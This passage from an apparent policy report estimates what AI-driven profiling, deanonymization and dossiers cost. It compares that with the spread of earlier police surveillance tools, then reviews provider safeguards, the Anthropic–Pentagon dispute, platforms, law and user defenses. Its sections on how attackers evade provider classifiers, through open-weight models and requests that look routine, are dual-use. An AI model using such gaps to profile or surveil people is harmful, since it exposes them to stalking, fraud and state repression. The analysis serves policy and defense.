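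Cybercrime brings in enough money for a criminal group to afford screening a whole country. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission estimates that consumer fraud losses in 2024, including unreported ones, were as high as $195.9 billion. A text screen of every American adult would cost less than 0.01% of the FBI's figure. But a criminal group probably doesn't have everyone's posts, and it has no reason to screen people it can't reach.

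Other expenses will limit scammers more than the price of models. Stolen money has to pass through the bank accounts of "mules", often recruited under false pretenses, and banks close those accounts when they find them. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, which studies defenders who use AI agents to pose as victims, treats mule accounts as a finite supply that scams use up. Wasting a scammer's tokens this way would achieve little by itself. In the furniture scam, defenders would need about 2,300 fake buyers for each real payment to wipe out the profit. Getting the scammer to reveal a mule account that a bank can then close probably does more damage.

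### One attacker, one target

The cost of covering a population doesn't matter to someone interested in a single person. A stalker looking for a former partner's anonymous account can pay an AI agent $1 to $4 for an attempt, and $16 for the online research that cost $284 when professional investigators did it. The stalker's gain isn't money, but it still has to be worth the price to them. Someone obsessed enough to wait outside a house would probably have paid $284, so the lower price mainly adds people who are less obsessed, or who wouldn't have dared to tell an investigator what they wanted.

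Employers could also afford dossiers. Short ones on 50 applicants cost less than $150, and full ones on three finalists cost $300, which is little compared with a year's salary. An employer can also look for reasons to reject someone without telling the applicant, who then bears the risk of errors and may never learn that a dossier contained a false claim.

Many small attackers can together reach a large part of a population without any of them paying much. If one American adult in a hundred had a short dossier compiled on someone they knew, the dossiers would cover up to 2.7 million people and cost about $8 million in total, but no individual would spend more than $3.

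## How quickly did earlier surveillance technologies spread once they were cheap?

Surveillance technologies have usually become routine for police between two and nine years after an ordinary department could afford them. Searches that only required a request to a company took about four years. License plate readers, which departments had to buy, mount and maintain, took about nine. The record is thin and leaves out most tools that failed or stayed secret, so it supports only a range of estimates for how long AI profiling might take to become routine.

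### The tenfold rule

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. Justice Alito joked that in the eighteenth century this would have taken a very tiny constable hiding in a coach. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates what the alternatives to GPS tracking would have cost the FBI.

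An agent costs an estimated $50 an hour in pay and benefits. A lone agent on foot soon gets noticed or loses the suspect, so tailing someone secretly takes five agents, or five cars. With a beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in the suspect's car, two agents in one vehicle can follow from a few miles away. A GPS tracker takes four agent-hours to install and remove, plus a $40 monthly fee. The estimates for phone tracking use the prices phone companies charged police for location data in 2009.

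| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and two agents | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

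From these figures they proposed a rule of thumb. If a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, it removes a practical limit that used to protect people, and courts should treat its use as a search under the Fourth Amendment. A beeper is about 2.6 times cheaper than five cars, and in 1983 the Court allowed police to use one on public roads. A GPS tracker is about 295 times cheaper than a beeper over 28 days, and in *Jones* the Court found a search. The rule fits both outcomes, but they derived it from those outcomes, so the fit is weak support. They concede that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

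The rule's result also depends on how long the tracking lasts. A tracker costs $240 however long police use it, while a beeper costs $200 to install and remove plus $105 an hour. The beeper costs ten times as much as the tracker only after about 21 hours. By the rule, then, the tracker removes the old limit on following a car for a month but not for an afternoon.

The costs exclude equipment and the time needed to study the results, but they show how much staffing once limited the police. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 trackers running. Bankston and Soltani calculate that tailing the same number of people would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau had. That figure assumes five agents per suspect, each working around the clock. If agents worked 50-hour weeks, filling those five posts would take about 17 agents per suspect, or 50,000 in all.

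### AI profiling under the same rule

The table compares human and model costs for the attacks in earlier sections. The human costs are based on the private investigators' rate of $72 an hour, except for the Twitter profile, which uses Du and colleagues' estimate.

| Task | Human cost | Model cost | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 50,000 tokens of a person's posts | $176 | 0.54 cents | About 32,000 |
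| Profile a Twitter account's owner, at GPT-4 prices | $30 | 59 cents | 50 |
| The same profile, at late 2026 prices | $30 | 1.3 cents | 2,300 |
| Try to name an account's owner, if a person needs two hours | $144 | $1 to $4 | 36 to 144 |
| Answer 55% of intrusive questions about a person | $284 | $16 | 18 |
| Compile a full dossier | $2,200 | $100 | 22 |

All of these attacks pass the test. Screening posts passes by a wider margin than any location technique, since even Sprint's $30-a-month tracking was only about 6,000 times cheaper than surveillance with five cars. The dossier agent passes narrowly. If an investigator spent more than about ten minutes checking its answers, the total cost would exceed $28 and the agent would no longer be ten times cheaper than the professionals.

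The test compares the cost of following one person by two methods, so passing it tells us little about surveillance of whole populations. Even at a tenth of the investigators' $284 per person, covering all US adults would cost $7.7 billion. GPS trackers passed the test, costing hundreds of times less than the method they were compared with. In a 2012 survey of more than 70 police agencies, 83% used them. But tracking every adult for a month would have cost $65 billion, and police kept using trackers on chosen suspects. The location searches that reached large numbers of bystanders were those where a company had already collected the data. Text screens are more like those searches than like GPS tracking, because the attacker reads material that already exists.

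### How to date each step

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming affordable and its use becoming routine, and its length depends on how those two dates are defined. Here, a technology counts as affordable from the first year a police department could start using it for less than about $130,000 after any grant (what an FBI agent cost in a year). It counts as routine from the first year with evidence that most large agencies had it, or that police in one country used it more than 10,000 times a year. Some of the evidence shows only that use was routine by a certain year, so the lag calculated from it is an upper limit.

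### Location data that companies already held

Police located O. J. Simpson through his cell phone as he fled arrest in 1994, but such tracking was rare and imprecise. Federal rules later required phone companies to be able to locate emergency callers, and most could do so by about the end of 2005. From then on, a police department needed only a legal request and a small fee to locate a phone.

*Law Enforcement Collecting Information on Millions of Americans from Mobile Phone Carriers*, released in 2012 by the office of Edward Markey, then a congressman, gave the first national count of police requests to carriers: more than 1.3 million in 2011. That total includes requests for text messages and wiretaps as well as locations, but location requests alone pass the threshold of 10,000 a year. According to Softpedia's *Authorities Request Subscriber Info from US Mobile Operators 1.3 Million Times*,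 Sprint reported 196,434 court orders for location. If those orders cover the five years that Markey asked about, Sprint received about 39,000 a year.

AT&T received about 261,000 law enforcement requests in 2011 and collected just over $8 million in fees, or $31 per request. The ACLU notes that AT&T's requests had tripled in five years, while most other carriers' had grown 12% to 16% a year. Police use was therefore probably routine well before 2011. Counted from 2005, the lag before routine use is at most six years and may be much shorter.

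Google's location data let police start with a place and find the people who had been there. Its Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes for more than 500 million users, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Under a "geofence" warrant, Google gave police data on phones that had been near a crime scene. Google received its first such warrant in 2016. Criminal Legal News' *Google Confirms Increasing Police Reliance on Geofence Warrants* gives later totals of 982 in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, with 96% from state and local police. By then, geofence warrants made up more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, according to The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021).

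Geofence warrants went from one to 11,554 in four years because they needed no new equipment and Google had set up a standard procedure for answering them. Google ended the practice in July 2025, when it moved the location data onto users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. A year later, the Court ruled that they involve a search.

Police can also buy location data without a warrant. Phone apps pass users' locations to advertising companies, and brokers resell the data. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had spent $190,000 on such data in 2018, and that Customs and Border Protection had bought it too. The Associated Press found in 2022 that local police could subscribe to a service called Fog Reveal for as little as $7,500 a year, but it found only about 40 contracts, with nearly two dozen agencies out of roughly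 18,000 nationwide. Geofence warrants may partly explain the low number, since they gave police similar information without a subscription.

### License plate readers

A license plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their plates and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. According to Traffic Technology Today, British police scientists invented it in 1976 and had working prototypes by 1979, which they tested at the Dartford Tunnel. One purpose was to stop car bombs planted by the Irish Republican Army. *Automated License Plate Recognition* recounts that the British government piloted fixed cameras in nine police forces only at the end of the 1990s. The US Border Patrol began using readers at about the same time.

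American police followed with license plate readers in the 2000s. A reader is of little use without a good list of wanted plates, so the best date for when ordinary departments could afford a useful system is 2004, when the FBI approved a program to share its own list. The ACLU reports that a system once cost more than $30,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites later prices of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new device, and as little as $50 per camera for software that reads plates from a department's existing cameras.

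*Local Police Departments, 2013* (Reaves) reports that more than three quarters of departments serving 100,000 or more people had license plate readers by 2013, which makes the lag nine years for large departments. Only 17% of all local departments had them. *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2019) found readers in at least two thirds of agencies with 100 or more officers, more than triple the share ten years earlier. If that share rose along the usual S-shaped curve, it passed 50% in about 2014, which agrees well with the 2013 survey.

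Federal and state grants paid for much of the growth in license plate readers. RAND's *License Plate Readers Are an Important Police Tool* (2014), which describes a study of seven departments, reports that many agencies had bought readers with grants but had no money to maintain or replace them. They also lacked the time and training to analyze the records the readers collected.

Private companies now run much of this surveillance. Flock Safety's network scans vehicles 20 billion times a month into a database that police can search nationwide, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. That would average about 70 scans a month for each of the roughly 285 million vehicles registered in the United States.

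### Face recognition and city cameras

Face recognition shows how long a technology can stall when it works badly. In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl and then installed the same kind of system in a nightlife district. They dropped it two years later, having made no arrests with it. Also in 2001, the sheriff's office in neighboring Pinellas County began building a system for the easier task of comparing single photographs with mugshots, and other agencies later joined.

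Many departments could afford to search by 2011, when the FBI began letting some states use its mugshot collection. Researchers at Georgetown Law estimated in 2016 that one in four US police departments could run a search or ask another agency to run one, and that police made about 8,000 searches a month on the Pinellas system alone. That is 96,000 a year, well past the threshold for routine use. But the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board, which advises a police equipment maker, wrote in 2019 that widespread use was "for the most part, hypothetical". Both can be accurate if a minority of agencies ran most of the searches.

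Convenience sped up police adoption of face recognition. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that more than 600 agencies had started using Clearview AI's face search in the previous year, often after an officer took a free trial. Public concern about racial bias slowed adoption. Several cities banned police from using face recognition, and Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped or paused sales to police in 2020. StateScoop's *To avoid bias and reduce crime, police turn to license plate readers* describes departments that chose plate readers instead.

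City cameras spread quickly in Britain because the national government helped pay for them. Bournemouth installed one of the first street systems in 1985, but few towns copied it for almost a decade. In 1993 a shopping-center camera filmed two boys leading away the toddler James Bulger, whom they later killed, and public support for cameras grew. From 1994 the government gave about £38 million to nearly 600 local schemes, or some £65,000 each, and local partners had to find the rest. By the late 1990s, about four years after the grants began, almost every large British city had a system.

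American cities had no comparable national program. Olean, New York, put police cameras on its main street in 1968, but Reaves reports that only 49% of local police departments in the 2013 survey used cameras to watch public areas.

### The adoption lags

The table applies the two dating rules to each technology.

| Technology | First use | Affordable | Routine | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
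| Phone-company location requests, US | 1994 or earlier | About 2005 | 2011 at the latest | 6 years at most |
| Geofence warrants, US | 2016 | 2016 | 2020, by number of warrants | 4 years |
| License plate readers, US | Late 1990s | 2004 | 2013, in large departments | 9 years |
| Face recognition, US | 2001 | 2011 | 2016 at the latest, by searches; not by 2019, by share of agencies | 5 years at most by searches, more than 8 by agencies |
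| Purchased app-location data, US federal agencies | 2018 or earlier | 2018 or earlier | About 2020, from press reports | About 2 years |
| Purchased app-location data, US local police | 2018 or earlier | 2018 | Not by 2022 | More than 4 years |
| City cameras, Britain | 1985 | 1994, with grants | Late 1990s | About 4 years |

The rows on face recognition, app-location data and British cameras have less evidence behind them than the others, and moving any of their dates by two years would be reasonable. The federal app-location row has the weakest evidence, because agencies rarely disclose how often they use such data.

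### Why AI profiling may not follow the same pattern

The technologies in the table mostly succeeded and became public. Leaving out most failures, such as Tampa's crowd scanner, which never became routine anywhere in its original form, makes the lags look shorter. Secrecy can make them look longer, because a program can be routine for years before anyone outside knows about it. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, but the public saw no proof until 2013. Even ordinary police use can go unreported, and The Markup found that thousands of geofence warrants appeared to be missing from a California government database.

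Software spreads faster than equipment. A decade after plate readers began spreading quickly, Lum and colleagues found an average of only about eight per agency, because each reader serves one patrol car or one stretch of road. Clearview AI could add 600 agencies in a year because an officer needs only a login, and an AI profiling service would work the same way. How geofence warrants spread is therefore a better guide to AI profiling than how plate readers did.

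Adoption can also reverse. After *Jones*, the FBI had to get warrants for its 3,000 trackers or switch them off, and geofence searches of Google's data ended nine years after they began. The lags in the table measure how long a technology took to become routine, but they don't measure how long it stayed in routine use.

Agencies can own a surveillance tool without making much use of it. Lum and colleagues found that officers decided for themselves when to use plate readers and that agencies seldom kept track. London's police reported in 2009 that they solved about one crime a year for every thousand cameras in the city. These tools were underused partly because nobody had time to watch the footage or study the records. A language model can do that work, so the same agencies might start using an AI profiling tool much sooner than they did their plate readers.

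The table also shows when most large agencies, or thousands of officers, adopted a technology. But a single agency can screen a whole country's text. Mali's Lakana 360 took in the traffic of 25 million SIM cards without needing other governments to adopt a similar system. For population-scale attacks, the lag of the quickest adopters therefore matters more than the typical lag.

### A range for each kind of actor

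For **police**, a lag of three to eight years is reasonable. Geofence warrants took four years, phone requests at most six, and face searches at most five. Plate readers took nine, but departments had to buy and maintain the equipment, so eight years is a generous upper limit for a subscription service. The three-year minimum allows for budget cycles, purchasing rules and training. Police may adopt profiling sooner if a vendor they already have a contract with adds it to its product, as Clearview AI was testing in 2026.

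Intelligence services probably need one to three years to adopt a surveillance technology once it is cheap. Federal agencies took about two years to adopt purchased location data, and the first AI cases look at least as quick. Cheap models about as good as GPT-4o were on sale by December 2024, and the state-linked surveillance that Anthropic found took place between January and July 2026, so the lag there was at most 19 months. Services that insist on their own secure, isolated computers may take longer, which is why the range extends to three years.

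Private firms can move within two years, and sometimes at once. They don't need to wait for grants, and platforms that already hold the text also have the engineers and computers. Meta launched its AI assistant in September 2023 and began using people's conversations with it to choose ads in December 2025, a little over two years later, though it spent part of that time building an audience. A data broker without the text has to acquire it first, which could easily take longer than adopting the model.

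## What could prevent an affordable attack from being used?

A European company that screened strangers' posts for signs of illness would probably break the law, and its AI provider could close its account. An intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, using data it has bought, faces neither obstacle. For such a service, the main limit is often the staff time needed to follow up on the results.

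### Model providers

AI companies write usage policies that restrict profiling and tracking, and they train their models to refuse some requests. They also run classifiers, programs that scan traffic for signs of abuse, so that staff can close the accounts responsible. The state-linked cases in Anthropic's threat report show that monitoring has found real operators, though one office was already producing thousands of investigations a month when it was found.

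Safeguards should work best against large attacks. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity argues that they don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because of its scale. A provider may miss a request about one neighbor, but it would have 270 million chances to notice someone submitting 270 million profiles. A text screen of all US adults would still be easy to overlook. Spread over a month, it would be less than 0.5% of the tokens Google processes, and each request would look much like one from a company sorting customer emails.

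### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tested whether a provider could keep such a limit against a powerful customer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained the background on the podcast EconTalk (2026). In the summer of 2024 the Pentagon agreed to a contract that barred it from using Anthropic's Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration kept both limits when it expanded the contract a year later. That fall Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, decided that the Pentagon had to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but kept those two.

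The company argued that the law permits too much. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Dean Ball added on EconTalk that much of national security law does not treat the analysis of purchased data as surveillance, so a shortage of analysts had been the main protection.

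Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Michael said the Pentagon is not the FBI, according to Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, but the Pentagon does include the NSA.

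The two sides were partly using different definitions of "mass surveillance." If the term covers only what is already illegal, a clause against it places no new limits on the Pentagon. If it includes running a model over purchased records of millions of Americans, the clause prohibits something the Pentagon may legally do.

On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

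OpenAI reached its own deal within hours. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) published terms that allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. That limit did not cover data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, citing Axios. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on March 2 that bars intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs. OpenAI says this lets it check for violations, and it can end the contract if it finds any.

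Critics found several gaps:

- **Intent.** Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose data turns up in a large dataset collected for another purpose.
- **Legality.** An OpenAI executive said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze Americans' data in bulk. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* replies that the government has stretched what is technically legal for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose purchased phone-location data appears in the 2022 advisers' report, is itself part of the Pentagon.
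- **Coverage.** The contract doesn't apply to the FBI, ICE or the Department of Homeland Security, which do much of the government's domestic investigating.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming what the contract requires. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document, released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

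The Pentagon had little trouble finding other suppliers. On May 1 it signed agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the German broadcaster DW. The companies accepted "any lawful use", according to a *New York Times* report in the Miami Herald. The Pentagon had banned contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon itself for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This suggests that one provider's refusal can delay a rich government by roughly six months.

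Courts have split over the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not blacklist Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms and criticizing it, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). She left open whether a company's limits on how its technology may be used are protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) by EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

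A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorized tasks. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. Until then, other providers have a reason to avoid setting limits. The technology industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

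EFF's objection applies whoever wins. EFF argues that Congress should pass privacy laws, rather than leaving a few officials and an AI company to decide in private contract talks how exposed Americans are to surveillance.

### Open models and harmless-looking tasks

Even if every provider refused, an attacker could still use an open-weight model, and these are already good enough for trait profiles and many deanonymization attempts. In February 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts whose users had used them to write about and debug a tool for monitoring anti-China protests in Western countries. OpenAI believed the tool ran on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so the ban would have ended ChatGPT's help with the code without stopping the tool from running.

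Providers also see only part of an attack. Summarizing a person's posts or ranking a list of candidates is ordinary work, and the harm may depend on who chose the person and why. The OpenAI researcher on Windows on Theory gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI agents. Each agent could behave well and still have no way to know that its superiors had picked a taxpayer for political reasons. A human auditor could learn this from the news, but the agent has only the information in its task. A provider can recover some of that context by comparing requests across an account, but only for models run on its own servers.

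### Platforms

The cheapest attacks need text held by platforms, which restrict bulk access with login pages, request caps, fees and lawsuits. These restrictions have worked against companies that depend on official access. In 2016 Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia, which helped police follow protests through social media posts, after the ACLU published records about it. Geofeedia soon laid off about half its staff.

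Platforms have a poor record of stopping scrapers, who collect pages without permission. In 2021 the phone numbers and other details of 533 million Facebook users appeared on a hacking forum. Scrapers had gathered them by abusing a feature for finding friends. Several large platforms told Clearview AI to stop scraping in 2020, when it had about 3 billion photographs. By 2024 it reported having more than 50 billion.

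American courts have given platforms only partial help. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping LinkedIn's public pages probably did not violate the main federal hacking law. LinkedIn still won its case against the scraper, hiQ, by showing that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. A platform that wants legal protection therefore has to put its posts behind a login, which also hides them from readers without accounts and from search engines.

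Official access would be cheap enough if a platform allowed this use. In 2023 Reddit began charging heavy users of its API 24 cents per 1,000 requests, and one request can return up to 100 posts or comments. The average Reddit account that Du and colleagues studied had 857 items, which would take about nine requests, or 0.2 cents, to collect. Collecting 270 million such histories would cost about $600,000, less than half the price of screening them. Reddit's power to refuse a customer is a much stronger barrier than its fee. But a platform's restrictions don't apply to its own use of the data, and a government can sometimes compel a platform to hand data over.

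### American law

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and generally requires a warrant for them, but it doesn't restrict companies, employers or criminals. Under the third-party doctrine, it gives little protection to information a person has given to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

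*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created an exception. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations, 12,898 points in all, without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that police need a warrant for seven days or more of such records. It based this partly on cost, calling phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient compared to traditional investigative tools". That description could also fit a text screen. The Court's 2026 decision on geofence warrants also favored privacy, but neither case dealt with posts anyone can read or records an agency buys.

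Agencies have argued that they can buy without a warrant what any company can buy. The law professor McKenna writes that purchased data, combined with AI, can reveal more than court-authorized surveillance. The 2022 advisers' report warned that unlimited access could give agencies power that "may exceed our constitutional traditions" (quoted in Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data*). Agencies also share records with each other. Nazzaro reports that ICE has been receiving taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service and health-insurance data from Medicaid.

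Internal rules are the main limit on intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data. Nextgov's *Spy agencies must craft safeguards for using sensitive commercial data, ODNI says* (2024) describes a framework under which the agencies write their own procedures. In September 2026 the agencies published their first report on how much sensitive data they buy. Federal law enforcement publishes nothing comparable, according to Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026), and Sherman wants Congress to require such reporting.

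The leading proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would make government agencies get a warrant before buying personal data from brokers. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana adopted a similar rule for its state and local agencies in 2025. Neither measure would affect a model that reads public posts.

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so state laws are the main limits on data brokers. Maryland's law is among the strictest, but *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that advocates allege brokers are breaking it by selling data to police and immigration agencies. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. A foreign intelligence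 service can still scrape the data, steal it or buy it through a front company.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes much further because it covers inferences as well as collected facts. A company needs a legal basis to process anyone's personal data and, in most cases, explicit consent to process data about health, politics, religion or sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this stricter rule also covers data that reveals such a trait only indirectly. A company that screened people's writing for signs of illness would therefore need consent from millions of strangers. The regulation has an exception for sensitive facts that people have plainly made public themselves, but tidewrack's posts about night shifts and a bad knee would be a weak basis for applying that exception to anything she had not stated.

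Enforcement is hard against a company with no European office. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI more than €90 million in total. Clearview says the regulation does not apply to it, and the regulators have struggled to collect.

The EU AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. The bans cover scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases, predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone, and using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's politics or religion. They also cover "social scoring", rating people by their behavior or personality in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. The bans don't cover inferring politics from text. A government that ranked citizens by their posts would break the social scoring ban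 only if it used the ranking to treat them badly.

Neither law covers national security. European intelligence agencies also buy commercial data, and *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, from the Berlin think tank interface, recommends that oversight bodies regularly review logs and what agencies use the data for. British agencies need a warrant to keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them, but a 2024 law relaxed the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

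| Law | Whom it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment, including *Carpenter* | US police and federal agencies that search people or demand their records | Companies and criminals; public posts; in the agencies' view, purchased data |
| State privacy laws, such as Maryland's | Companies and data brokers | Most government use of data |
| GDPR | Companies and most public bodies that process Europeans' data | National security; purely personal activity; police, who have separate rules |
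| EU AI Act bans | Companies and public bodies, including police | National security and the military; most inference from text |

Criminals are missing from the second column because these laws add little to the fraud and blackmail laws that scammers already break.

### What users can do

Deleting old posts helps only if the attacker doesn't already have a copy. Volunteers archived most of Reddit for years, and those files still circulate. Deletion works better with data brokers, at least in California, where a law requires registered brokers to start processing deletion requests sent through a single state website in August 2026.

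Posting less also helps. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, people who had mentioned only one film in both places were far harder to link than those who had mentioned ten. People who keep separate accounts for separate subjects get part of this benefit without writing less.

A person can also have a model rewrite a post before publishing it. IncogniText, a method described by Frikha and colleagues in 2024, changes the text so that it points to a wrong value for a trait, such as a different age or job, while keeping the meaning. In their tests, this cut the share of private traits that a model could infer by more than 90%.

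Rewriting is also cheap. At the text screen's prices, a model could read and rewrite all 40,000 tokens of tidewrack's posts for 2 cents, and a small model on her own phone or computer could do it without sending the drafts to anyone. But an identity is harder to hide than a trait. The best model in Wen and Li's test still named most people despite false details, and the planted details in the decoy test barely slowed the dossier agent. A user would also have to keep rewriting for years, changing each post before anyone copied it, and couldn't rewrite what relatives and employers publish.

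These defenses mostly protect the few people who use them. Tidewrack might become too expensive to identify, but a government's screening of 270 million people is barely affected if 1% of them disguise their writing. However, the people with the most to hide are the most likely to disguise theirs, so the protection may matter most in the cases a government cares about.

### Acting on the results

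A screen produces a list of people, and somebody usually has to investigate them. If a screen of all US adults flagged 1%, the list would have 2.7 million names. The FBI had 13,785 agents when Bankston and Soltani made their calculations. If each agent checked one person a day and did nothing else, they would need about 196 working days to get through the list. False matches add to the work, because agents have to investigate those people before ruling them out. Older police states also needed large staffs to investigate people. According to Windows on Theory, 1% of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time employees.

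An agency can shorten the list by flagging fewer people, as the staged search does. The agency would then use cheap inference to choose better targets for the same number of investigators. That is still a large change for the people chosen, but it would affect thousands of people rather than millions.

Staff time is a much weaker limit when the follow-up is a decision made on a computer. An official can refuse a visa or open a tax audit from a desk, and an employer can reject an applicant in seconds. A scammer can give the list to an AI agent that starts the conversations. If agents took over the paperwork of tax investigations, as in the Windows on Theory example, a government could investigate its opponents as cheaply as it found them. Limited staff time would then protect people mainly from actions that need someone to be physically present, such as interviews, searches and arrests.

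Surveillance can change behavior even without any follow-up. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* draws on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects* to argue that people who expect to be watched censor themselves and conform. The effect grows when the watching is personal, its consequences are uncertain and the watcher has authority. In the essay's example, cameras in Beijing recognized Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted over unpaid loans, and a billboard displayed his name, face and ID number and labeled him untrustworthy. The essay also warns of a slower harm to society, since same-sex relationships and marijuana gained acceptance partly because some people could first break the rules in private.

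The best-known measurement comes from Penney's earlier work. After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programs in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Hardly any of those readers can have been investigated for reading Wikipedia. Interest in the subjects may have been fading anyway, although Penney compared them with other articles to allow for that. Reading less is also a milder effect than staying silent about politics, and silence is harder to measure.

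Surveillance changes people's behavior only if they know or suspect it is happening, so a secret screen doesn't deter anyone until it leaks. A government that wants people to censor themselves therefore has a reason to publicize its screening. Citizens could once doubt that anyone had time to read their posts, but the threat is believable now that a model can screen a person's posts for half a cent. A government could get much of the self-censorship it wants by announcing a screen and punishing a few of the people it flagged.

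## When will each kind of actor be able to afford it?

Intelligence services, police forces, advertising platforms, data brokers and criminal groups can all afford a text screen already. An intelligence service with $1 billion a year to spend could probably buy a full dossier on every American adult sometime between 2028 and 2030. Those dates depend on nearly all of the $100 cost of a dossier being for model use, which is getting cheaper, rather than for searches and records, which may not. If more than $3.70 of that $100 stays fixed, $1 billion a year will never be enough to cover every adult.

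### Patel's camera sum

The best-known published forecast is about video. In March 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. To show that AI removes the old staffing limit on surveillance, he calculated what it would cost to run a model on the feed of every camera in the United States.

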